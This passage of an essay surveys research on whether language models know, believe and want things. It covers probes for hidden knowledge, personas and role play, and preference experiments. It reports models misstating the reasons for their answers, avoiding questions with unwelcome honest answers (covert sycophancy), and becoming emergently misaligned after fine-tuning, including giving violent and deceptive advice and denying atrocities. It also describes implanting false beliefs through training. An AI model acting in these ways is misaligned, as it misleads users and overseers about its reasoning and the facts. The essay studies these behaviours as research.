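| belief that helps to make correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |
| basic, and not definable by other concepts | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |

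Only 11% of the philosophers said that language models know things now, and 54% said that they don't. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 34% saying yes and 31% no. Asked whether language models could know things in theory, 24% of the philosophers said yes and 33% said no, while 55% of the computer scientists said yes and 21% said no. The rest were undecided or found the question unclear. Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists denied that non-humans can know things.

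These were small groups of volunteers, roughly 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists, judging the models of 2024. The result for the last definition is also weak evidence about the knowledge-first view, because philosophers who reject a definition under which a model can know falsehoods may still agree with Williamson.

### Knowing how to answer and knowing the world

A third of the philosophers and 44% of the computer scientists wanted different definitions of knowledge for humans and non-humans. Yildirim and Paul (2023) draw a similar distinction in *From task structures to world models*. They credit language models with *instrumental knowledge*, the ability to succeed at a wide enough range of tasks. People ordinarily have *worldly knowledge*, which relies on a world model. A world model is a mental representation that preserves the causal structure of things.

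It is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball, and people can work this out by imagining how the objects would move. GPT-4 answered correctly ten times out of ten. But when Yildirim and Paul asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it answered wrongly eight times out of ten. They suggest that GPT-4 may have been comparing how plausible the two phrases were, given its training text. This method works better for common phrases than for rare ones.

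Yildirim and Paul think a network that learns to predict text might acquire worldly knowledge through compression. The network has too few weights to memorise its training text, so it has to find a shorter description, such as one of the process that produced the text. That process includes the world people were writing about. Othello-GPT, which came to represent the board after training only on lists of moves, shows that this can happen. But it needed over a million training examples for a board of 64 squares, and each square had its own token. Ordinary text corresponds to the world much less neatly. In one study, the distances between colours in a language model had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the distances in human colour perception. Yildirim and Paul therefore expect language models to have mostly instrumental knowledge and a limited amount of worldly knowledge.

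GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one may well get the sphere right. The distinction between worldly and instrumental knowledge is still useful because each leads us to expect different behavior. If a model has worldly knowledge of balancing, it should answer correctly however we word the question, and also when we ask about a melon and a crate instead. If its knowledge is only instrumental, it should do worse as the wording becomes less common.

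### Can a language model have justification?

A model might answer a question correctly however it is worded and still lack justification for its answer. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever discuss a sceptic who argues that language models have no senses and so can't gather evidence about the world. The sceptic concludes that they have no justification, and therefore no knowledge.

Cappelen and Dever reply that something has to explain why ChatGPT is so good at answering questions, and that the obvious explanation is that it knows a lot. If you tell it the colour of your car and then ask it what the colour is, its evidence is what you told it. Its evidence is harder to identify when it answers that the capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar. Cappelen and Dever deny that the training text told it so, because the network didn't understand English while it was being trained and so couldn't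 be told anything. They add that it rejects some of what was in the text and knows some things that weren't.

Cappelen and Dever suggest that ChatGPT believes things because training has inclined it to say them, and that these inclinations are also its evidence. They compare this to our sense of grammar. An English speaker can tell at once that "Seven polite ladders forgave the soup" is grammatical and that "Ladders the forgave polite seven soup" isn't. She relies on an impression formed by long exposure to the language, not on a theory. If her impression is evidence about grammar, perhaps a model's inclination to continue a text about Mongolia in a certain way is evidence about Mongolia. Cappelen and Dever admit that it may be evidence only in an extended sense.

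A weakness of the comparison is that English grammar, unlike the capital of Mongolia, depends on how people talk. Someone who learned from English speakers' talk could hardly be badly wrong about their grammar. A model that invents a book title also seems to follow the same sort of inclination as one that answers "Ulaanbaatar". A model's inclination to give an answer is therefore good evidence only on subjects where it usually leads to the truth, and researchers would have to measure that for each subject.

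ChatGPT can also defend many of its answers. When Cappelen and Dever asked whether the Velvet Underground influenced punk, it described the band's abrasive sound and bleak lyrics and named groups the band had inspired. This looks like justification, but the reasons a model gives on request may not be the ones that led to its answer. In Freedman and Toni's experiment, models often misreported which attribute had mattered most to their choices.

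### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

A single answer is a poor measure of what a model knows, because it can change with the wording or the random draw. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, look at how a model scores many possible answers. On their definition, a model knows a fact to the extent that it ranks correct answers above plausible wrong ones:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

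Each pair has one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question. The full definition averages K over every way of wording the question, and the model knows the fact perfectly if the result is 1.

An external score uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, while an internal score can also use the model's activations. A model has *hidden knowledge* if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K over many facts than any external score. Here is an example with invented scores for the question of who wrote *Emma*.

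| Candidate answer | Correct? | External score | Internal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Austen | Yes | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Austen | Yes | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Emily Brontë | No | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| George Eliot | No | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Fanny Burney | No | 0.02 | 0.20 |

On the external scores, "Jane Austen" ranks above Eliot and Burney, and "Austen" ranks above only Burney. That is three of the six pairs, so K is 0.5, which is what random scores would give on average. On the internal scores, "Jane Austen" ranks above all three wrong answers and "Austen" above two, so K is 5/6, or about 0.83.

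Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' makers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. They chose these subjects because the answers are hard to guess and easy to mark. For each question, the model gave one answer by always choosing the most probable token, and 1,000 more by random sampling. Another language model marked the answers. If the correct answer from the dataset wasn't among the model's answers, the researchers added it.

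They used three external scores: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of the word "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct. For the internal score, they trained a probe on about 2,000 other questions to predict from the model's activations whether an answer was correct.

The internal score gave a higher K than every external score in all three models. The average relative gap was 40% (for example, 0.84 instead of 0.60), but it ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it once.

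When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, accuracy was 12% higher, in relative terms, than with the model's single most probable answer. They estimate that a further 40% gain would be possible if the models also produced the correct answers that the probe would have ranked first but that never appeared in the samples.

Some of the gap between the internal and external scores may come from the method. The definition compares an internal score with every possible external one, but the experiment included only three. The probe was also trained on thousands of labelled answers, while the external scores used none. Each question had only one wording, so the experiment doesn't show that the models would rank the answers the same way if the question were reworded. However, the probe was tested on facts that weren't in its training data, so it must have been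 using some relevant information in the activations.

Whether we should call this knowledge depends on what we want to predict. Someone who hears that Gemma knows who wrote a certain book will expect it to name the author. In the extreme cases, it fails to do so in a thousand attempts, and the external scores would have predicted its answers much better. The hidden knowledge does predict what an engineer could get out of the model with a probe.

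### Can a model tell what it doesn't know?

People who know a subject well usually have some idea of where their knowledge ends. One way to test for this in a model is to ask it whether its answer is correct, as Gekhman and colleagues did for their third external score. The probe ranked answers better than the models' verdicts did, so the activations contained some information that the verdicts left out.

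But K only measures how well a model ranks the answers to each question, not whether it recognises questions it can't answer. Halving every score in the table above wouldn't change K. To recognise its ignorance, a model would need to calibrate its scores across questions, giving every candidate a low score when it doesn't know the answer and at least one a high score when it does.

Even a model with a fair idea of what it doesn't know may not act on it, as we saw with models that could decline to answer or use a search tool. So an observer who thinks a model "knows that it doesn't know" should be cautious about predicting that it will decline or search.

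### Knowledge that doesn't govern behaviour

In *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, Broersen (2025) argues that this kind of failure is general. He accepts that chatbots have knowledge, in roughly the sense in which books contain it, but claims that the knowledge they express in conversation is never the basis for their behaviour. His main example is chess. A chatbot can recite the rules perfectly, including obscure ones, play quite well for a while, and then make an illegal move. Chatbots also apologise for a mistake and immediately repeat it.

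Broersen supports this with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on chess books that state the rules wrongly but describe games in which the players follow the real rules. The model would learn both patterns, so it would state the wrong rules when asked but play by the right ones, and nothing in it would detect the conflict. He thinks actual models seem consistent only because the people who wrote their training texts were guided by what they knew. Those writers are therefore the common cause of what a chatbot says and what it does. More training makes the two match more closely, but in his view it will never make one cause the other.

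The thought experiment shows that training *could* produce a disconnected model, but not that ordinary training does. People can be disconnected in a similar way. A child who learns a false rule of grammar at school may recite it all her life while often breaking it, yet much of what she knows still guides what she does. There is also evidence against the claim that chatbots' knowledge never guides them. For example, Slocum and colleagues taught a model a false baking temperature, and the model also used it when writing oven software.

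Broersen expects the reply that people often fail to act on what they know. He answers that a person who is shown the contradiction will explain it or change something, whereas a chatbot apologises because its training rewarded apologies. His answer suggests a good test, in which researchers point out a contradiction and see whether the model behaves differently in later tasks. He offers examples and arguments rather than such an experiment, but the examples are still a reason to specify which tasks we have in mind when we attribute knowledge. If we say that a chatbot knows the rules of chess, we may be able to predict very well what it will say about castling but only poorly whether it will castle legally.

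### Does "knows" predict more than "believes"?

In Williamson's example, a burglar who knows that there is a diamond in the house keeps searching for it because his belief is hard to dislodge. Some of a model's correct answers might likewise be harder to dislodge than others when a user disputes them.

In an invented example, a model gives 200 correct answers, all with a stated confidence of 0.9. For 100 of them, it relied on facts that appeared in many forms in its training data, and it keeps 90 of these answers when a user misleadingly argues that it is wrong. For the other 100, it relied on a cue in the prompt that happened to suggest the right answer, and it keeps only 40. If an observer knows only the model's confidence, her best prediction is a 65% chance that the model will keep each answer. The average squared error of that prediction is 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.23. If she can also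 tell the two groups apart, she can predict 90% for the first and 40% for the second, which reduces the error to about 0.17.

We can say that the model knows the answers in the first group and is merely right about those in the second, or that its beliefs have robust support only in the first group. Both descriptions divide the answers in the same way, so we need answers on which they disagree to tell which one predicts better. Suppose we add 100 false answers that the model also met in many forms, such as popular misconceptions, and it keeps 90 of these too. It can't know them, because they are false, but its belief in them has robust support. An observer who sorts all 300 answers by knowledge will predict that the model keeps 90% of the known answers and 65% of the rest. If she sorts them by robust support, she will predict 90% and 40%, which is correct for all three groups.

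Slocum's experiments with training documents showed that real models do have false beliefs of this stubborn kind. Those experiments and *Same Answer, Different Future* suggest that a belief's origin helps predict what will happen to it, but they give no sign that its truth does. Stated confidence may also leave much unexplained, since in Pal's experiments it only modestly predicted which disputed answers Gemini 2.5 Pro would keep.

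None of these experiments directly compares knowledge and belief as predictors, but researchers could adapt Gekhman and colleagues' method to do so. K measures something like knowledge, because it counts only the pairs that a correct answer wins. The margin by which the model's favourite answer beats the others, whether or not it is correct, would measure belief. Researchers could record both, tell the model that its answer is wrong, and see which measure better predicts whether it changes its answer. If adding K to the margin didn't improve the predictions, we wouldn't need to mention knowledge to predict which answers the model will keep.

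Knowledge should be a better predictor when the model can check its answers. If the model looks up all 300 in a reliable source, the source will confirm the first 200 and contradict the last 100, so we should expect the model to revise only the false ones. Robust support and truth together predict this, though robust support alone doesn't. Knowledge might then add something only for well-supported beliefs that are true by luck, such as a date that thousands of web pages copied from one person's careless guess. It is hard to see why a model would treat that date differently from one it knows.

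Saying that a system knows something has an advantage over saying what it believes when the observer lacks the information. Suppose Ana has forgotten when her supplier is coming but is sure that her calendar agent has read his latest message. She can say that the agent knows when he is coming, and predict that it will keep the right hour free, without knowing the hour herself. To say what the agent believes, she would have to name a time. She could say that it has a reliable belief about the time, but that is very close to saying that it knows. Her prediction will fail if the agent read the message but doesn't use it, just as a chatbot may recite the rules of chess and break them a few moves later.

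## Which entity holds the states, and what are they about?

Ana can say that her calendar agent knows when the supplier is coming, but the same weights may also run calendar agents for thousands of other people. Her claim needs a subject (whatever has the knowledge) and a content (what the subject knows), and both are hard to identify in a language model. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) describes a model that states that the Earth orbits the Sun and then, playing Aristotle, asserts the opposite. Perhaps the weights have one belief and the character has another, or perhaps a single subject believes that the Earth orbits the Sun and is pretending otherwise.

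### The weights, the hardware or the conversation

Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to virtual entities tied to particular conversations. He avoids the question of whether they really believe anything by speaking of quasi-beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief that it's raining if we can interpret it, from its behaviour, as believing that it's raining. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for quasi-belief. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes him as admitting that quasi-beliefs are easy to have. Even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has one about the layout of the flat.

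Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report three reasons Chalmers gives for not treating the weights as the subject of mental states. First, the weights define an abstract function, which needn't be running anywhere. Second, they don't change during a conversation, although whatever we are talking to seems to learn things as we go. Third, and most important for prediction, they produce such different behaviour in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits all of it.

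The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and one chip may be working on several conversations at once. An instance avoids both problems, because it is the weights running on one conversation, wherever the computation happens. But a company can also switch models partway through a conversation, for example by sending a hard question to a slower model that reasons at length. Chalmers therefore prefers what he calls a thread, a series of instances in which each continues the conversation from the one before, with the earlier text working rather like memory.

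Beckmann and Butlin prefer the instance, because a transcript leaves out much of what connects one step to the next. When a model processes a token, it stores information it can use for every later token. In Llama 3 70B, by their calculation, the 101st token draws on the previous 100 through 64,000 separate links. Some of this information resembles an intention. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. A feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude had written any of the second line, and the line ended with that word. If a different model had taken over after the first two words, it would have had only the transcript, and it might have ended the line with "habit" instead. If the same model moves to another server, it rebuilds nearly the same stored information from the transcript, so the plan survives.

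The better choice depends on what we want to predict. If a user has mentioned her name, either model will probably use it, so we can attribute the belief about her name to the thread. To predict the rhyme, we need to know which model is writing.

### Playing a role

In 2023, Murray Shanahan and two colleagues proposed thinking of a chatbot's conversation as role play. The model has learned from text by all sorts of people and can continue a conversation as any of them. We can then say what the character believes and wants, as we do with Hamlet, without attributing those states to the model.

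They also deny that the model commits to one version of a character at the start. Suppose a chatbot says it has thought of an object for a game of twenty questions. After answering several questions, it reveals an object that fits its answers. If we resample that last reply, it may reveal a different object that also fits. Apparently it hadn't chosen an object at the start, though an honest human player would have.

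This view suggests attributing two sets of beliefs in the Aristotle example. Aristotle's beliefs help us predict what the model will say next about the heavens, while the model's usual beliefs help us predict what it will say when the user ends the game and asks for help with astronomy homework. But Congdon objects that if one instruction can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, they are predictions suited to the context rather than psychological states, and the term "quasi-belief" isn't very useful.

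Sturgeon and colleagues tested how deep such reversals go. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B play fifteen characters, including Darwin, and used false claims that each character would have accepted, such as that light waves travel through an invisible ether. They induced each role in several ways, including prompting the model and, separately, training it on 300 questions and answers in character. Llama played the characters convincingly, but the readings of a truth probe hardly moved. Training on the questions and answers raised the probe's readings for the characters' false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones.

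The researchers also presented one of these claims as the model's own statement and then told it that many experts disagreed. The trained Llama defended the character's false beliefs 14% of the time, but defended truths that the character would also accept 65% of the time. It often backed down while still speaking as the character. So the role changed what the model said much more than what it would defend, which is a good answer to Congdon in these cases.

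A more intensive kind of training had a larger effect. For each character, the researchers wrote a short description of its outlook, trained the model to prefer answers that fitted that outlook, and then trained it on reflections written in character. After this training, Llama defended the false beliefs 62% of the time, and its probe readings for them rose by 0.12. It also became much more likely to deny modern discoveries. The claim that a particular model is only playing a role can therefore be tested, and it may be false.

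The probe might be tracking how plausible a statement sounds, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge. Its readings helped predict which claims a model would defend, but only weakly. Other evidence is less favourable to the idea that roles don't change the model's beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Lampinen and colleagues in which an internal direction for truth gave different readings depending on which character the model had adopted.

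### Can a persona be the subject?

Beckmann and Butlin distinguish roles from personas, which they define as stable profiles of beliefs, values and traits that a model can return to in many contexts. A model can play Darwin, but they don't think it has a Darwin persona. They think the evidence is strongest for two personas, a helpful assistant and a malicious one. Researchers found the malicious one by accident when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began giving violent and deceptive advice on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. A possible third is "Aura", Chalmers's name for the conscious being that people who email him believe has emerged from their long conversations with a chatbot.

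In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen3 32B had taken on a persona called Aura and asked it ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then shifted the model's stored information about its earlier replies towards the assistant persona, without changing the transcript or the weights. The model now called itself a language model all ten times. This suggests that a persona persists partly through what the model stores about its past replies.

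They propose two ways for a persona to be a subject. It could be confined to one conversation, or it could be the same subject in every conversation where those weights produce it. The table shows how many subjects there would be on each view in three situations.

| Candidate subject | Two users talk to the same assistant | The company switches models during a conversation | The assistant turns into Aura during a conversation |
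|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | One | Two | One |
| Instance | Two | Two | One |
| Thread | Two | One | One |
| Persona within a conversation | Two | Two | Two |
| Persona across conversations | One | Two | Two |

The case for attributing mental states to personas is that they have more coherent values than whole conversations do. For example, Beckmann and Butlin report that an assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a model pushed much further into the character doesn't. An observer who knows only that the model is speaking as Voldemort can't predict whether it will refuse a harmful request.

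The case against treating Aura as a new subject starts from memory. After a brain injury, the railway worker Phineas Gage behaved so differently that his friends said he was no longer Gage, yet we usually think the same man survived. Aura likewise has access to everything the user told the assistant. If Aura is a new subject, it starts out with beliefs that another subject formed.

A persona that spans conversations has the opposite problem. Two users might tell Aura contradictory things about a recent event, and Aura would then believe both. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times. The comparison may keep the view from being absurd, but we still couldn't predict Aura's answer without knowing which user was asking. For prediction, it seems best to attribute values to the persona and beliefs about a user's affairs to the instance. Beckmann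 and Butlin allow that there may be no single correct answer about which entity holds the states.

### One patient, five lines of reasoning

Two instances of a model can also reach different beliefs about the same case without changing roles. Smolin and Wilder, who found that one number predicts most of a strong model's answers about a patient, tested this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For thirty cases from each of their three subjects, each model wrote five separate openings in which it reasoned about a question such as how likely the patient was to have kidney disease. The researchers then asked for a numerical probability five times after each opening, which gave 25 answers per case from each model.

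About half the variation among the answers to a single case came from differences between the openings. In symbols, the share is

*V*(between openings) / [*V*(between openings) + *V*(within openings)]

where *V* is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. With invented figures, suppose the average answers after different openings have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the answers after any one opening also have a standard deviation of 5 points. Both variances are 25, so the share is one half. An observer who knows only the weights and the patient can predict the overall average, with a typical error of √50, or about 7 points. If she also knows the average that follows from this instance's opening, her typical error falls to 5.

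The weights could still account for more than half of what a model believes, because the calculation leaves out differences between patients. The same weights might reliably give one patient about 5% and another about 60%. The cases were also uncertain, and different openings would probably have little effect on whether a model believes Paris is in France.

In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder collected twenty openings per case and asked all sixteen questions after each. They predicted an instance's decisions from its own stated probabilities, then from those of an instance with a different opening, and also made the predictions in reverse. The other instance's answers were usually informative, but the instance's own answers generally predicted better, sometimes much better. So we can start with what models with these weights usually believe, but we should read an instance's reasoning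 before predicting what it will do. The same method could compare personas by testing whether one persona's answers predict another's about the same patient.

### True beliefs or knowledge?

Once we have chosen a subject, we need a way to decide what its states are about. Davidson's interpreter faces this problem with a speaker whose language he doesn't know. He has to assume something about her beliefs to work out what her words mean, because he can't learn her beliefs without understanding her words. Following Davidson's principle of charity, he should choose an interpretation on which she is mostly right. If she says "kova" whenever it rains, he should take it to mean "it's raining" rather than "it's dry", which would make her wrong every time.

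Williamson proposes choosing the interpretation on which the subject *knows* most. In a case modelled on one of his, Tom sees a woman in a café sitting by the window and wearing a hat. From her face, he guesses that she is a Danish dentist who is divorced, left-handed and fond of opera. All five guesses are wrong about her, but they happen to be true of a woman in the kitchen whom he has never seen.

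Five of Tom's seven beliefs are true if his word "she" refers to the woman in the kitchen, but only two are true if it refers to the woman by the window. A rule that counts true beliefs gives the absurd result that he is thinking about the woman in the kitchen. But his beliefs about her would be true only by luck, so none of them would be knowledge. He does know two things about the woman by the window, so Williamson's rule correctly picks her. Davidson could reach the same result, because he also held that in the simplest cases a belief is about whatever causes it. Williamson's rule doesn't need this extra condition, because we usually can't know such things about people we have had no contact with.

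### What does "high risk" mean?

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2024) discusses a neural network called SmartCredit, which assesses loan applicants and labels some of them "high risk". A banker who refuses someone a loan because of this label assumes that it is about whether the applicant will repay. But nobody gave the network a definition of risk, so something else has to connect the label to risk.

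A human speaker's intentions might make the connection. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a language model's words have literal meanings only if they are produced with certain intentions, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions. Lederman and Mahowald argue in the other direction, from the meaning of invented names to the model's intentions.

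Cappelen and Dever think theories of meaning have been modelled too closely on humans. They keep the externalist idea that what a word is about depends on its history and surroundings, but drop details that fit only human speakers. SmartCredit's history would include the records of past borrowers from which it learned to use the label.

Cappelen and Dever adapt Williamson's rule to choose among the many ways of removing the human details from a theory of meaning. Their version maximises the knowledge of the people interpreting the system, rather than the knowledge of the system itself. In an invented example, SmartCredit labels 200 of 1,000 borrowers as high risk, and 120 of them (60%) later default, compared with 30 of the other 800 (under 4%). The banker can learn something from the label if she takes "high risk" to mean that someone is unusually likely to default, but she will mostly be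 misled if she takes it to mean that they have a long surname.

Cappelen and Dever suggest that the contents of some AI states may have no human counterpart. For instance, SmartCredit might respond to a pattern of forty details that is associated with missed payments, moving house and changing jobs, but isn't the same as any of them. "SmartCredit believes that Lucie is likely to default" would then be only a rough translation. If the pattern predicted SmartCredit's labels better than "likely to default" did, we would have reason to invent a word for it.

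People can lack a word for something and still be able to understand it. Doctors often name a group of symptoms before they know what connects them, and other people can then learn the word. Contents that no human could grasp are harder to reconcile with Cappelen and Dever's rule, because interpreters can't gain knowledge from a translation they don't understand.

### Does the rule attribute too much knowledge?

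Under Williamson's rule, a system gets no credit for truths it had no way of learning. A model whose training ended before an election might correctly name the winner under an odd interpretation of its words, but that would be luck rather than knowledge.

The rule seems more likely to go wrong by giving a system contents it can't be wrong about. Suppose we interpret "high risk" as "scores above the threshold in SmartCredit's own formula". SmartCredit is then right about all 1,000 borrowers, and not by luck. If the label means "will default", SmartCredit is wrong about 110 of them: 80 who repaid despite the label and 30 who defaulted without it. A rule that counts pieces of knowledge would favour the first interpretation. But then nobody could say that SmartCredit had been wrong about Lucie, which is what she would want to say if she had been refused a loan because of its label.

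Cappelen and Dever's version can avoid this result if we give more weight to knowledge that matters to the interpreter, since the banker wants to know about repayment, not the formula. However, a regulator investigating discrimination might learn more by treating the label as a sign of the applicant's neighbourhood. It would be odd if the label's meaning changed when the regulator read it. The label is better described as meaning one thing and letting the regulator infer another, but a rule based on the interpreter's knowledge needs some way to distinguish what the label means from what the interpreter can infer from it.

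We can't use either version to determine whether a system has beliefs. For example, someone who has already decided that Dennett's lectern has a mind could use Williamson's rule to conclude that the lectern knows where it is.

### A model trained on falsehoods

Williamson's rule allows for isolated false beliefs, even though we could always reinterpret them as true. For example, Slocum and colleagues trained Llama to believe that cakes bake at 450°F. We could make this belief true by taking its "450" to mean 350, but then the model would be wrong about arithmetic and every other use of the number. The reinterpretation would lose much more knowledge than it gained, so under the rule the belief is still false.

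If the errors are systematic, it may be correct to reinterpret the model's words. Suppose developers swap "north" and "south" throughout the training text, so that the model says Norway is south of Italy. Either it has thousands of false beliefs or it uses "south" to mean north. The rule favours the second interpretation, and a traveller who translated the model's directions that way would arrive in the right place.

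A harder case is a model trained on a king's propaganda, which claims victories in battles he lost. We could say that the model has false beliefs about the battles, or that it knows what the propaganda says about them. The rule favours the second description because it credits the model with more knowledge. But suppose we ask the model who collected taxes in a disputed province the following year. The propaganda doesn't mention this, and the model infers that it was the king. False beliefs about the battles explain this answer more naturally. We should therefore use the rule only to choose among interpretations that predict the model's behaviour about equally well.

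Sturgeon and colleagues studied a real model with many false beliefs, a version of Llama that became emergently misaligned after they trained it on bad medical advice. The model defended 56% of the false claims in their test, most of which weren't about medicine, and drew conclusions consistent with them 82% of the time. It defended ordinary truths only 35% of the time. On the truth probe's scale, claims such as denials of historical atrocities moved 0.28 of the way from false to true. Reinterpreting the model's words to make these denials true would make many of its other beliefs about history false, so the rule allows the interpretation that the model is simply wrong.

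The researchers' method relies on a similar assumption. The misaligned model's truth direction had rotated by about 55 degrees, so they trained a new probe on ordinary statements labelled true or false. That probe can show what the model believes only if the model is still right about most of those statements. If a model had learned falsehoods about nearly everything, the same procedure could produce a probe that classifies statements the model believes as ones it disbelieves, and vice versa.

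## What must a theory of AI minds include besides belief and knowledge?

Suppose we have settled which instance of Ana's calendar agent we mean, and that it has a belief about Friday at four. We still can't predict how it will answer a client who asks for that time, because we don't know what it wants. Frankish (2024) makes a similar point about conversation in *What are large language models doing*. We have a reason to ask a question only if we want to know something and believe that the other person may know it.

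### One refusal, two explanations

The agent turns the client down. It may believe that Ana is busy on Friday at four and want to avoid clashes, or it may believe that she is free and want to keep her Friday afternoons empty. Either pair of states would lead to the same refusal. To tell them apart, Ana can show the agent that her diary is clear on Friday. The agent should then accept the client if it only wanted to avoid clashes, but refuse again if it wanted to keep her afternoon empty.

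Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Robert Stalnaker, who defines belief and desire in terms of each other. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. An observer therefore has to work out both states together, from several actions.

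On a rival theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case. A system without experiences would then have no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that we can conceive of someone who acts purely out of duty and takes no pleasure in it. Whoever is right about the word "desire", we need Stalnaker's kind of desire to predict actions.

### How coherent are a model's preferences?

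Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for desires by having 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always answered "A" would be scored as indifferent.

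They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number that represents how much the model prefers it. Utilities vary randomly around an average μ, with variance σ², and the chance that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)] )

where Φ turns the gap into a probability using the normal curve. If the average utilities are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses *x* about 84% of the time.

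If a model prefers a parrot to a kayak, a kayak to a bicycle and a bicycle to a parrot, no set of utilities can fit its preferences. Random choices would produce a cycle like this in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. Fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

Some of the preferences were alarming. From GPT-4o's choices, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) suggests that the forced choice may have created this ranking. Its experiment used the same countries with a four-point rating scale, which had no neutral answer, and a five-point scale, which had one in the middle. A hierarchy of countries appeared on the four-point scale, but the ratings were much more even on the five-point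 scale.

The criticism casts doubt on calling the fitted utilities values, but they can still predict forced choices. A woman with no interest in football may still favour the team in blue whenever she has to choose. We could predict her next choice, but that would give us no reason to expect her to buy a ticket.

### Choosing work and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models and made each one do whichever task it chose, so that the choices had a consequence. In one experiment, each model chose between a shorter list of items and one twice as long. At similar output lengths, models tended to choose the shorter list more often for tedious work, such as converting numbers to Roman numerals, than for creative work, such as writing metaphors. The gap was larger for more capable models.

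Wang and colleagues conclude that models are averse to tedium. But the same choices could come from a model that wants to avoid mistakes and believes that 160 conversions will probably contain one. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the model a reliable converter but requiring it to write out every answer itself. If it still chose the short list, tedium would be the better explanation.

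A second experiment offered models pairs of questions to answer. Most came from the website Quora, but an AI pipeline wrote twenty "leisure" questions to elicit what models write when they can write anything, which is mostly contemplative essays, often about memory or attention. Nearly every model liked the leisure questions best. I am less sure than Wang and colleagues that this shows a taste for leisure. Only the leisure questions in that set were written by an AI, and the models also preferred well-written prompts, so they may have been responding to style.

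Models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The estimated effect was −310 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, which means a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar, more comfortable one only about 14% of the time.

These experiments help show what a chatbot wants. It might want to please the user, to be helpful and honest, or to do whatever the prompt asks. The last possibility explains little here, since the prompt left the choice open. A helpful and honest model could still want to avoid the question, though Wang and colleagues treat the avoidance as covert sycophancy and say that such a model would have no such aversion. A tactful doctor who would never lie to a patient may still hope that a colleague delivers the bad news. We would expect the same avoidance from a system that wants both to be honest and not to upset people,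 because answering forces it to act against one of those desires. Its answer when it can't avoid the question would show which desire is stronger.

Preference cycles again became rarer as capability increased. However, several models strongly favoured one position, such as whichever option came first. When Wang and colleagues excluded those models, the trend weakened for the Quora questions and was no longer distinguishable from zero for a set of professional tasks. They prefer the results for all the models, on the grounds that a model with cyclical preferences is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for measuring coherence. But if a model always takes the first option, we can easily predict its choices without mentioning desires.

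Other work on economic choices is similarly mixed. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found broad support for treating models as agents with stable preferences, and summarised a model's attitude to risk in a single number. They also trained an open model towards preset levels of risk tolerance, and its choices closely matched those levels. But Wang and colleagues cite a study by Yamin and others in which models' revealed preferences were only moderately coherent.

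### Do preferences make a model try harder?

People usually work harder for things they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do too. They first repeated Mazeika's procedure with seven models and four kinds of outcome: policies, and lives saved among different religions, nationalities and animal species. On average, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held out from the fitting.

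The models then entered a writing competition in which they wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. One version of the prompt used an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other used one it had ranked low. Three AI judges compared the two entries without seeing the outcomes.

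| First version of the prompt | Second version | How often the first version's entry won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked highly | Outcome the model ranked low | 51.2% |
| Told how important it was to do well | Not told | 76.8% |
| Called a "world-class" writer or translator | Called a "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when told to, so the tasks left room for improvement and the judges could detect it. But offering a prize the models "preferred" did not reliably change the quality of any model's work on any task. They did no better when the prize was saving a thousand human lives than when there was no prize.

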